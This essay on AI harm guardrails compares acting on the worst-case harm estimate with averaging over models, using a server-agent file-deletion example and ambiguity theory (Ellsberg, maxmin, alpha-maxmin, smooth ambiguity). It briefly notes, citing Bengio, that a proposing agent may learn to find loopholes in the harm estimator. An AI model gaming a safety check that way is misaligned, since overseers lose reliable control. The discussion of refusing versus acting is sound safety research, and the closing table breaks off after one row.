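# Should an AI system act on its most pessimistic estimate of harm?

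## Several models, one action, different harm estimates

Decision-making under model uncertainty means choosing what to do when several hypotheses about the world fit the evidence but give the possible outcomes different probabilities. Economists and statisticians have worked on this problem for about a century. In AI safety, it comes up in the design of guardrails, which are checks that estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. A system that learns from data often has several models (some researchers say "theories") that it cannot rule out, each with its own harm estimate. To get a single number to compare with the threshold, the guardrail can average the estimates, giving better-supported models more weight, or take the highest.

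Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use an imagined committee to motivate taking the highest harm estimate. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm estimates amounts to a vote, so the committee can approve a harmful action if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this because it cannot be lower than the correct member's.

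That much is hard to dispute. Its downsides, and whether they are worth accepting, are less clear, and some numbers will help.

### A worked example

Take an AI agent that looks after a company's servers and is about to delete a folder of old files. Freeing the space is worth 1 unit. If somebody still needs the files, that is the harm, and it costs 20. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0. The agent has three models of what the folder contains:

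| Model | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Expected value of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-harm | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| High-harm | 0.05 | 0.2 | −3 |

The last column is an expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Expected utility theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. If harm has probability p, deleting has an expected utility of 1 − 20p, which is positive as long as p is below 0.05, the break-even harm probability.

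The posterior weights come from Bayes' rule. A model's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight (how plausible it was before the data) times its likelihood (how probable the data are if the model is true):

$$P(\text{model} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{model}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

If the agent started with equal weights on all three models, the weights in the table mean its data were 14 times as probable under the low-harm model as under the high-harm one.

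Now average. The posterior average, meaning the harm probability that results from weighting each model's estimate by its posterior weight, is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0132.

This is well under 0.05, and deleting has an expected value of 1 − 20 × 0.0132 = 0.736, so the agent deletes the folder.

The plausible set contains the models that the agent still takes seriously after seeing the data. The worst-case harm estimate is the highest harm probability from any model in this set. If all three models are in the set, the worst-case estimate is 0.2 and deleting is worth −3, so the agent leaves the folder alone.

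Averaging still takes the high-harm model into account. That model has a twentieth of the weight but supplies about three quarters of the average (0.010 out of 0.0132). If the severity of the harm were 100 instead of 20, the break-even probability would be 0.01, which is below the average, so an agent that averages would refuse too. A designer who thinks that some harm is terrible can assign it a higher severity. Taking the worst case adds caution beyond what the severity already expresses.

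The two rules can also recommend different amounts of the same action. In *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis*, Berger, Berger and colleagues (2020) worked through a stylized choice of how long to close schools early in the COVID-19 pandemic, using three models of how much closure helps. The best closure would be 20, 0 or 10 weeks, depending on which model is true. Averaging with equal weights gives 10 weeks. The worst-case rule gives 20 weeks, because Berger and colleagues take the worst model to be the one in which children do most of the spreading.

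Which model counts as "worst" can depend on the baseline, though. The 20-week answer presumably requires a score that includes the toll of the epidemic itself, so that heavy spread among children lowers the score. If the score includes only the net benefit of closing schools compared with leaving them open, the model in which closure does nothing has the lowest score for every length of closure, and the same worst-case rule keeps the schools open. The folder example is simpler because refusing is worth 0 whichever model is true.

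### Risk and ambiguity

If the agent can trust the weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it is not obvious why it should treat uncertainty about models differently from uncertainty about dice. A 5% chance of a 20% chance of harm is a 1% chance of harm. The usual reply is that the agent can't trust these weights the way it can trust the odds of a dice roll.

Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe a 70-year-old smoker who enters his cholesterol and blood pressure into five online calculators of heart-disease risk, all from respectable medical institutions. Two put his ten-year risk at 25%, one at 27%, one at 50% and one at 53%. He could average them and get 36%, but he has little reason to weight them equally and no reason to choose any other weights.

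Economists call this situation ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Under risk, by contrast, the decision-maker knows the probabilities and is uncertain only about the outcome, as in roulette. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, trace the term to Daniel Ellsberg, who described ambiguity in 1961 as a matter of the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information".

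Many authors say "Knightian uncertainty" instead, after the economist Frank Knight, who contrasted risk with uncertainty in 1921. The label is a little unfair to Knight because, as Machina and Siniscalchi explain, his contrast was about whether *objective* probabilities exist, ones that a person can deduce or count from frequencies. Knight thought that people without objective probabilities still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability, which is much closer to averaging than to taking the worst case.

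The folder example can be read either way. A strict Bayesian, who holds that all uncertainty should take the form of probabilities, would treat 0.0132 as the agent's probability of harm and see no remaining ambiguity. Someone who questions the equal priors behind the weights would see three candidate probabilities and only a rough idea of how to weigh them.

### Which models are in the set

The worst-case answer in the example depends entirely on one model with a weight of 0.05. Without that model, the worst-case estimate drops from 0.2 to 0.01, deleting is worth 0.80 even in the worst case, and the two rules, which otherwise disagree, both lead to deleting.

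Under the worst-case rule, any model with a harm probability above the break-even point of 0.05 makes the agent refuse, however small the model's weight. Suppose the agent starts with only the low-harm and middle models, then adds a third with a weight of one in a million and a harm probability of 0.06. The worst-case rule switches from deleting to refusing, while the average barely changes. The high-harm model's weight would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.24 to push the average above 0.05, with the other two models sharing the remaining weight in their old proportions.

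Evidence also affects the posterior average and the worst-case estimate differently. Suppose the agent sees ten similar deletions, none of them harmful. Under the high-harm model, the probability of that outcome was only about 0.11, so the model's weight falls from 0.05 to just under 0.006, and the posterior average falls from 0.0132 to about 0.0044. The worst-case estimate stays at 0.2, even after a thousand harmless deletions, unless the high-harm model is removed from the set.

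So a worst-case rule needs a second rule for deciding which models to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one kind, in which the decision-maker grades each candidate probability function by its reliability, picks a threshold, and takes the worst case over those that pass. In the folder example, the simplest version is a cutoff on posterior weight. A cutoff of 0.04 keeps the high-harm model, so the agent refuses, but raising the cutoff to 0.06 excludes that model and the agent deletes. The idea of taking the worst case gives no reason to prefer either cutoff.

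Every model in the set may also be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treat this as a separate kind of uncertainty, beyond risk and ambiguity. They question the assumption, common in formal work, that the set includes the correct model. If deleting the folder actually has a 0.4 probability of causing harm, even the most pessimistic estimate, 0.2, is too low.

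### Two reasons to be pessimistic

People who recommend pessimism may be recommending either of two things, and the arguments for one don't automatically support the other.

One reason for pessimism is a dislike of ambiguity. Even if the agent has done all its sums correctly and 0.0132 is the right average, a decision-maker may dislike not knowing which model is true, and may want the more pessimistic models to have more influence than their weights give them. Berger and colleagues treat this as a preference, so which rule policymakers should follow depends partly on how prudent they want the policy to be. On this view, a decision-maker can have a reason to be pessimistic even when the average contains no error.

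The other is a correction for estimation error. Real systems have only estimates of harm probabilities, often from a neural network, and a system that searches for the action with the lowest estimated harm will tend to find actions whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose there are 100 possible actions, each with a true harm probability of 0.08, which is too high to be worth it given the payoffs above. The estimates are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be around 0.03. The agent picks that action expecting a value of 0.4, and actually gets −0.6 on average. Even an agent that is neutral about ambiguity should therefore shift that estimate upward.

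Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, uses the term "as-if optimization" for the habit of estimating a model's parameters and then making the decision that would be best if the estimate were accurate. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, lists the same worry among the open problems for harm guardrails. A learned estimator of harm will be imperfect, and designers still need to work out how to correct conservatively for its errors, especially if the agent proposing the actions may have learned to find loopholes in it.

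In principle, the right size for a correction depends on how large the errors are and how hard the agent is searching, and the correction should shrink as the estimator gets better. An attitude has no right size in that sense. In the folder example, an error in the weights would change the averaging agent's decision only if the high-harm model deserved nearly five times the weight it has. Whether that is likely is a factual question about how the agent got its weights, but whether the agent should refuse even when the weights are fine is not a factual question.

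### What "justified" could mean

The question of whether the agent is justified in refusing to delete the folder could mean at least three things, and a rule can do well under one meaning and badly under another.

The axiom test is whether the rule follows from acceptable axioms, which here are general conditions on preferences. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another is the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two acts should depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a full list of such axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility with a single probability for each event, a result that favors averaging. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the theorem gives people a reason to adopt *some* probability without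 specifying which one, and that it leaves no room to answer "I don't know". The worst-case rule has its own axioms, which weaken Savage's.

The guarantee test is whether the rule gives a bound on the true probability of harm. The posterior average does not, because if the high-harm model is true, 0.0132 is too low by a factor of 15. The worst-case estimate does give a bound if one of the models in the set is true. But a valid bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, the harm probability of every action is at most 1, and a guardrail that relied on that bound would block everything. Bengio's list of open problems also includes the need to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

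The performance test is whether agents that follow the rule do better than agents that follow the alternatives. Manski argues that one should judge a decision rule by how it performs across all the states of the world one considers feasible, not just those one's model allows for.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which agents choose repeatedly between two options, one of which gives a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that option also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. A Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky and averages over the two kinds of world. The worst-case agent judges each option by how it does in the worse of the two, without assigning a probability to either.

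When 99% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, the two agents behaved almost identically. When the Bayesian agent instead started with a 1% prior on risky worlds, it had a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the worst-case agent. Its median regret (the shortfall from the best policy for the true world) was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the worst-case agent. When Aryal and colleagues made 99% of worlds safe and gave the Bayesian agent the correct prior, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the worst-case agent. The Bayesian agent still had a catastrophe in 1.5% of these runs, while the worst-case agent had none.

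These results are not very surprising, because the experimenters chose both the trap and the size of the mistake in the prior. A 1% prior when the truth is 99% is about as wrong as a prior can be. To make a recommendation for real systems from such results, we would need to know how often those systems face traps and how wrong their priors tend to be when they do.

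## Ellsberg's urn and the axioms behind the worst-case rule

The axiom test requires only a list of conditions on preferences and a view on whether a reasonable agent should meet them, so it does not depend on how often real systems face traps. The best-known challenge to Savage's list is a bet on the color of a ball, and defenses of the worst-case rule usually start from it.

### Betting on the urn

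An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
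| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People commonly choose red over black, and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. This may be because the two bets they choose have a known chance of winning, as the last column shows.

No single set of probabilities fits this pattern. Suppose a person gives the colors probabilities r, b and y, and always prefers to bet on the more probable event. Choosing red over black means r > b, but choosing black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow means b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, which contradicts the first choice. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same two payoffs and differ only in which colors pay.

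These choices violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow: $0 in the first pair and $100 in the second. If the ball is not yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between winning on red and winning on black. So someone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer red-or-yellow in the second.

Machina and Siniscalchi point out that a person can violate the sure-thing principle and still assign a definite probability to every event. The urn choices are a bigger problem for the Bayesian picture because the proof above shows that no such probabilities fit them, assuming only that people bet on what they think is likelier.

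Comparing worst payoffs doesn't explain these choices either, because all four bets in the table have the same worst payoff, $0. If the choices come from pessimism, it must be pessimism about the probabilities.

### How common the pattern is

Ellsberg tried his examples informally on colleagues. Some, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms or said they would. Others broke them and, after thinking it over, stood by their choices. Savage himself was in this group when Ellsberg last tested him.

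According to Machina and Siniscalchi's survey, controlled experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern among business owners, actuaries and executives as well as students. In 1979, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of red balls in a 100-ball urn from 20% to 50%. If very few balls are red, nearly everyone should prefer betting on black to red, and on black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. If very many are red, nearly everyone should have the opposite preferences. Both combinations are consistent with Savage's axioms. Violations should appear somewhere in between, among people who already prefer red to black but still prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. They were most frequent when 33% of the balls were red.

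*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) cites a 2007 experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy as an estimate of how common ambiguity aversion is. In the experiment, which used two-color urns, about 80% of subjects were averse to ambiguity.

People aren't always averse to ambiguity, though. Suppose one urn contains ten balls of each of ten colors, and another contains the same colors in unknown numbers. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer the unknown urn for a bet on a single color, because the known chance of winning is only 10% and the unknown one might be better. Later experiments found that people also tended to prefer ambiguity when they had only a small chance of avoiding a loss, but disliked it when the loss itself was unlikely. The aversion was also much weaker when people priced each bet separately instead of choosing directly between them.

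Guardrails mostly check for small chances of a loss, and people do tend to be averse to ambiguity in such cases. But none of this evidence establishes whether their aversion is justified, or whether an AI system should copy it.

### The maxmin theorem

The idea of taking a worst case over probabilities predates Ellsberg's urn. Under the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in book form in 1950, a statistician works out each procedure's expected loss under every distribution that could have produced the data, then picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. Wald's rule is the ancestor of maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms about preferences in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989).

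In their setting, an act gives a result for each state of the world (here, each color of ball). A result can be a prize or a lottery with known odds. A half-and-half mix of two acts gives a fair coin flip between their results in each state.

Four of the axioms are fairly routine:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then mixing a small enough amount of h into f leaves it better than g, and mixing a small enough amount of f into h leaves it worse than g.
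- Monotonicity: an act whose result is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent isn't indifferent between all acts.

Certainty independence is the axiom that weakens Savage's approach. In the standard version of expected utility for this setting, a preference between two acts must stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, meaning it gives the same result in every state.

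The urn shows why the restriction matters. Suppose someone prefers red to black, and each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. The red–yellow mixture wins with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, depending on how many balls are yellow. The black–yellow mixture wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because black and yellow balls together make up 2/3 of the urn and the mixture wins with half that probability. The mixing has moved the ambiguity from the black bet to the red one, so a person who dislikes ambiguity may well reverse the preference. Mixing both bets with a sure $40 would not move the ambiguity, because it makes both less dependent on the urn to the same degree.

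Uncertainty aversion requires that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either one. Someone might be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, and dislike both because the chance of winning could be zero. An equal mixture of the two bets guarantees a 1/3 chance, since a composition that is bad for one bet is good for the other. The axiom therefore requires the agent to like hedging, or at least not to dislike it. It applies at all probabilities, so people who prefer the unknown ten-color urn but are indifferent about which color to bet on violate it.

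Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions such that the agent ranks every act f by

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)].$$

The agent computes the expected utility of the act under each distribution in C and keeps the lowest. The axioms determine C uniquely if it is required to be closed and convex (a convex set includes every weighted average of its members).

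To apply the formula to the urn, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let C contain every distribution in which red has probability 1/3. Red then scores 1/3 and black 0, while red-or-yellow scores 1/3 and black-or-yellow 2/3. These scores give the usual choices of red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. A smaller C gives the same choices if red still has probability 1/3 and the probability of black ranges from below 1/3 to above it.

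The distribution that gives the minimum depends on the bet. For the bet on black, it is the one with no black balls, and for the bet on red-or-yellow, it is the one in which all 60 are black. Because a maxmin agent doesn't apply one pessimistic belief about the urn to every bet, the rule can fit choices that provably fit no single probability.

The rule can also leave the agent indifferent between two bets when one is never worse and sometimes better. With the widest C, red and red-or-yellow both score 1/3, although red-or-yellow pays the same as red if the ball is red or black and $100 more if it is yellow.

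### From expected utility to harm estimates

Maxmin minimizes expected utility over a set of distributions, whereas a worst-case guardrail maximizes the probability of harm over a set of models. These come to the same thing if the action's benefit doesn't vary across models. Suppose the benefit is b, the harm costs s, refusing is worth 0, and model m gives a harm probability of p<sub>m</sub>. Then

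$$\min_m\,(b - s\,p_m) = b - s\,\max_m p_m,$$

so the model with the highest harm probability is also the one with the lowest expected utility. Maxmin allows the action when the highest harm estimate is below b/s. In the folder example, b is 1 and s is 20, which gives the familiar threshold of 0.05. (The convexity of C makes no difference, because an average of several models' expected utilities is never below the lowest of them.)

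Now suppose the models also disagree about how much space the deletion would free, and so about its benefit. Harm still costs 20 and the threshold stays at 0.05. Here are two folders, with two models for each:

| Folder | Model | Benefit | Harm probability | Expected utility of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Recent work | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Project files | Old copies | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
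| Log files | Full logs | 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Log files | Nearly empty logs | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 |

For the project files, the highest harm estimate is 0.20, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. Maxmin allows it because deleting is worth at least 0.8 under both models. For the log files, the highest harm estimate is 0.04, so the guardrail allows the deletion, but maxmin refuses because the agent might be taking a 1% risk for almost no benefit. In both cases, the model with the lower harm probability gives the lower expected utility.

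I don't think this problem is contrived, because benefits and dangers often go together, as they do for a large folder of recent work. Even if each action's benefit is certain, a guardrail with one threshold for all actions matches maxmin only for actions with the same ratio of benefit to severity. A designer may have good reasons to want a fixed limit on harm that no benefit can override, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't provide them.

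### Where the set comes from

The theorem also does not justify using the set of plausible models as C when designing a guardrail. Gilboa and Schmeidler start with an agent's preferences and derive C from them, whereas a designer starts with data, works out which models are still plausible, and then wants to know how the system should choose.

In the urn example, the agent's information allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) points out that the formula describes extreme pessimism if C contains all of those possibilities, but that nothing in Gilboa and Schmeidler's construction supports reading C that way, because their model doesn't include the agent's information.

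For example, a person with the same information might choose as if there were between 20 and 40 black balls. Black then scores 2/9 and red-or-yellow scores 5/9, so the person's choices still follow Ellsberg's pattern and satisfy all the axioms.

Someone else might consider every number from 0 to 60, and score each bet by weighting its lowest expected utility by 2/3 and its highest by 1/3. This is alpha-maxmin, one of the milder rules between the average and the worst case. Black would again score 2/9, and red-or-yellow 5/9. Machina and Siniscalchi report a result of this kind, which means we can't tell from bets on the urn whether a person applies the worst-case rule to a narrow set or a milder rule to a wide one.

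Gajdos and colleagues include information in the model by defining agents' preferences over pairs, each consisting of an act and a set of distributions that the information allows. Under their axioms, the agent applies maxmin to a set selected from within the allowed one. The selected set may be the whole allowed set or a single distribution, in which case the agent maximizes expected utility. Where an agent falls between these extremes depends on its attitude to imprecise information.

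An agent that averages also satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Its C contains one distribution, the posterior average, and it is indifferent between two equally good acts and their mixture, which uncertainty aversion permits. So the agent that deletes the folder at an average harm probability of 0.0132 and the agent that refuses at a worst-case estimate of 0.2 can both accept every axiom. To get a C with more than one distribution, we have to add an assumption such as a strict preference for the bets most people choose with Ellsberg's urn.

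More axioms can close the gap. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, treats the set of reasonable probabilities as separate from the agent's choices and requires the choices to respond to that set alone, so they must not depend on how someone labels or subdivides the possibilities. A compromise that gives extra weight to the "middle" of the set fails this condition, because splitting one possibility into two can move the middle. Together with ambiguity aversion, consistent choice and some technical conditions, the requirement leads to maxmin over exactly the reasonable set.

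This is the closest thing to an axiomatic argument for using the plausible set, but Nehring does not endorse the resulting rule. He calls ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response and objects that maxmin can put all the decision weight on one lopsided assessment. He would rather drop the requirement that choices be consistent across different menus of options.

A theorem of this kind also cannot oblige anyone to be cautious. Nehring describes representation theorems as compact redescriptions of behavior. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the formula describes them, but an agent that rejects an axiom has made no mathematical mistake. The case for maxmin can therefore be no stronger than the case for accepting the axioms and choosing a particular C.

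### Is it reasonable to dislike ambiguity?

Ellsberg anticipated the main Bayesian objection by imagining an exasperated defender of Savage who demands, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" The objection is that the agent has already considered the bad models and given each the weight it deserves. The agent should raise that weight if it is too low, but if it is right, giving the bad models extra influence makes the decision worse by the agent's own standards.

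The decision theorist Howard Raiffa offered a neater version in 1961. Someone with the usual preferences should presumably also prefer a coin flip between the two popular bets (red and black-or-yellow) to a coin flip between the two unpopular ones (black and red-or-yellow). But exactly one bet in each pair wins whichever ball is drawn, so both coin flips give a 50% chance of $100 and there is no reason to prefer either.

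A maxmin agent can answer that moving from preferences over single bets to preferences over coin flips between them requires the full independence condition, which the agent has already rejected. The two unpopular bets hedge each other, so their mixture has a better worst case than either bet alone. This answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already found independence compelling.

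I think Raiffa's argument is weaker outside betting. A bettor who is worried about the number of black balls can flip a coin to choose between black and yellow, which gives a 1/3 chance of winning regardless of how many balls are black. The agent deciding whether to delete the folder can't hedge this way, because it has no other action that turns out well exactly when deleting turns out badly.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. They argue that subjects bring a sensible habit from ordinary life into the laboratory. A person who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to avoid bets with unknown odds, but in the laboratory nobody is working against the subjects. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that ambiguity-averse agents can honor sunk costs or avoid free information.

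As evidence, they point to the people in Halevy's experiment who correctly reduced two-stage lotteries to a single probability. Of these, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, compared with 5% or fewer of the rest. But only 16% of the subjects were in the first group, and a correlation with skill at probability doesn't show that avoiding ambiguity is an error. Savage was certainly skilled at probability, and he avoided ambiguity too.

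If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, caution still makes sense when someone can manipulate the odds. A guardrail may face this situation when the agent whose actions it checks has learned to find its blind spots. The argument for caution would then come from game theory and would depend on what the agent can manipulate.

The Bayesian objection about double counting assumes that the agent can justify its weights, but the evidence may not support a single probability. Gilboa and Marinacci ask what could justify committing to one. Good reasons for a particular probability should also persuade other informed people. If equally reasonable people hold different probabilities and the agent has no answer to them, its own number is partly arbitrary, and it seems odd to call a weighty decision rational because it follows from such a number.

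Their smoker with the five risk calculators is in this position, and it isn't obvious that he should settle on a single number.

I find this persuasive as a defense of having more than one probability, but much weaker as a defense of acting on the worst one. An agent with no exact weights could still have good grounds for thinking that one model is far less likely than another, as the agent with the folder does after many harmless deletions. Maxmin makes no use of that knowledge once both models are in C.

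Ellsberg similarly thought that a cautious person could reasonably give the worst case some weight, but that relying on it alone would mean ignoring probability judgments supported by evidence. He proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its expected utility under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the reasonable distributions, with more weight on the best estimate as confidence in it grows.

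## Climate damages and the rules between average and worst case

Ellsberg's weighted score is one of several rules between averaging and maxmin. Economists have tried such rules on climate policy, where published models give different estimates of a very large harm.

Much of the disagreement concerns climate sensitivity, how much the planet eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, start from 20 published estimates of this number. Each estimate is a probability distribution, and the distributions differ in the probability of extreme warming.

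A Bayesian would weight each distribution, but Millner and colleagues argue that nobody has good weights. The studies use different climate models, statistical methods and observations, and they aren't independent of one another. Scientists can't rank them by fit to the historical record, because they already used that record to produce the estimates. Any weights are therefore largely a matter of judgment, whereas each distribution at least follows from a stated model and data.

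A planner who averages over the 20 distributions treats the weights as if they were as well supported as the distributions. A maxmin planner needs no weights, but judges each policy only by its worst distribution and ignores the other 19. Alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity are two attempts at a rule between these.

### Alpha-maxmin

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a decision-maker should look at the best case as well as the worst. With a set C of probability distributions, this gives the alpha-maxmin rule, which scores an act f by

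$$V(f) = \alpha \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + (1-\alpha) \max_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)].$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and measures pessimism. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 it judges every act by its most favorable model. (Some papers put α on the best case instead, so a value of α means little without the formula.)

In the folder example, deleting is worth −3 under the high-harm model and 0.98 under the low-harm one. Its score is

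−3α + 0.98(1 − α) = 0.98 − 3.98α,

which falls below 0 when α exceeds about 0.25. An agent with α = 0.2 deletes the folder, and an agent with α = 0.3 leaves it alone.

The middle model doesn't appear in this calculation. Suppose new evidence raises its harm probability from 0.01 to 0.19, while its weight stays at 0.25. The posterior average rises to 0.058, above the break-even point of 0.05, so an agent that averages now refuses. The alpha-maxmin score doesn't change, because 0.19 is still below the highest estimate of 0.2, and the agent with α = 0.2 still deletes the folder. Alpha-maxmin can therefore be less cautious than averaging, even though it gives explicit weight to the worst case. In the original example, it is less cautious whenever α is below about 0.06.

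An implausible best case can also distort the score. Suppose someone adds a far-fetched fourth model in which deleting the folder is worth 100, perhaps because the server is about to run out of space and crash. Even with α = 0.9, the score is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 100 = 7.3, so a very pessimistic agent deletes the folder because of a model that hardly anyone believes. Maxmin avoids this problem because adding a model can never raise an act's lowest expected utility.

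It is also hard to say what α measures. The previous section showed that a narrow set with maxmin and a wide set with a milder rule can lead to the same bets on Ellsberg's urn. The folder example has the same problem. With the three original models and α = 0.25, deleting scores −0.015. With a fourth model that puts the probability of harm at 0.4, and so makes deleting worth −7, the score is the same when α is about 0.125. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the agent has three models in its set or has four and is half as pessimistic.

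*Preferences with Changing Ambiguity Aversion* (Xue, 2017) considers a version of the rule in which the weight on the worst case may vary from act to act. In this version, if one set of distributions fits an agent's choices, every larger set also fits them with different weights, so observing more choices doesn't necessarily show which set the agent is using.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, add a condition that fixes the set. Suppose an agent prefers f to g, and still does when both acts are mixed in the same proportion with a third act, whatever the third act and the proportion. The opportunity to hedge then makes no difference to the comparison, and Ghirardato and colleagues call the preference unambiguous. They prove that these preferences determine a set C of distributions, and that the agent unambiguously prefers f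 to g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in C.

Once C is fixed, each act's score lies between its lowest and highest expected utility, and its position in that range gives a coefficient of ambiguity aversion for the act. Alpha-maxmin is the special case in which the coefficient is the same for all acts. Maxmin is the most ambiguity-averse attitude possible for a given C.

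Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, this construction gets the set from an agent's choices, which a designer doesn't have. α has no meaning apart from the set, so a team that has found a good α for a system with three models can't carry it over to one with three hundred, where the extremes will probably be further apart.

### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses every model. For a finite list of models, it scores an act by

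$$V(f) = \sum_m \mu_m \, \varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_m[u(f)]\big).$$

Each model m assigns probabilities to outcomes, which determine the act's expected utility under that model. The weight μ<sub>m</sub> is the agent's probability that m is the right model. In the folder example, the posterior weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

The function φ is increasing, and its shape describes the agent's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as averaging. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, bad models lower the score more than equally likely good models raise it. An agent with a concave φ would rather have an act whose expected utility is 0.5 under every model than one whose expected utility is 0 or 1 depending on which of two equally likely models is true. A risk-averse person prefers $50 to a coin flip for $100 for the same reason.

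Klibanoff and colleagues use an example to show what alpha-maxmin misses. In their example, two acts have the following expected utilities under four models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Act g | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The two acts have the same worst and best cases, so alpha-maxmin ranks them equally for every α. If the models are equally likely, the acts also have the same average, 2.5. But the value of g depends more on which model is true, so under the smooth rule any agent with a strictly concave φ prefers f.

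The rule follows from three main assumptions. The agent maximizes expected utility when it bets at known odds. It also maximizes expected utility when it bets on which model is right, though possibly with a different degree of caution. Finally, it values an act the same as a bet on the models that pays, under each model, the sure amount the act would be worth if that model were known to be true. If φ is concave, the agent is more cautious about bets on models than about bets at known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who guesses that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. The person considers this guess much less reliable than a known 20% chance in a lottery, and acts on it more cautiously.

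The smooth rule needs a specific φ before it gives any numbers. A convenient choice is the exponential form,

$$\varphi(x) = -\frac{1}{\theta} e^{-\theta x},$$

where a higher θ means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues show that this form has constant ambiguity attitude: if every result of two acts improves by the same amount of utility, the agent's preference between them never changes. So an agent that looks after servers would be no bolder about deleting a folder just because the rest of its job had gone well.

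The score itself is hard to read, so it helps to convert it to a certainty equivalent, which is the utility that would be exactly as good as the act if the agent could have it under every model. With the exponential form, this is

$$CE = -\frac{1}{\theta} \ln \sum_m \mu_m e^{-\theta \, \mathbb{E}_m[u(f)]}.$$

For the folder and θ = 0.5, the sum is

0.70 × e<sup>−0.49</sup> + 0.25 × e<sup>−0.40</sup> + 0.05 × e<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 0.429 + 0.168 + 0.224 ≈ 0.82,

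and the certainty equivalent is −2 × ln 0.82, or about 0.40. This is less than the 0.736 that an averaging agent expects, but still better than the 0 from leaving the folder alone. At higher values of θ, the last term dominates and the agent refuses:

| θ | Certainty equivalent of deleting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.74 | Delete |
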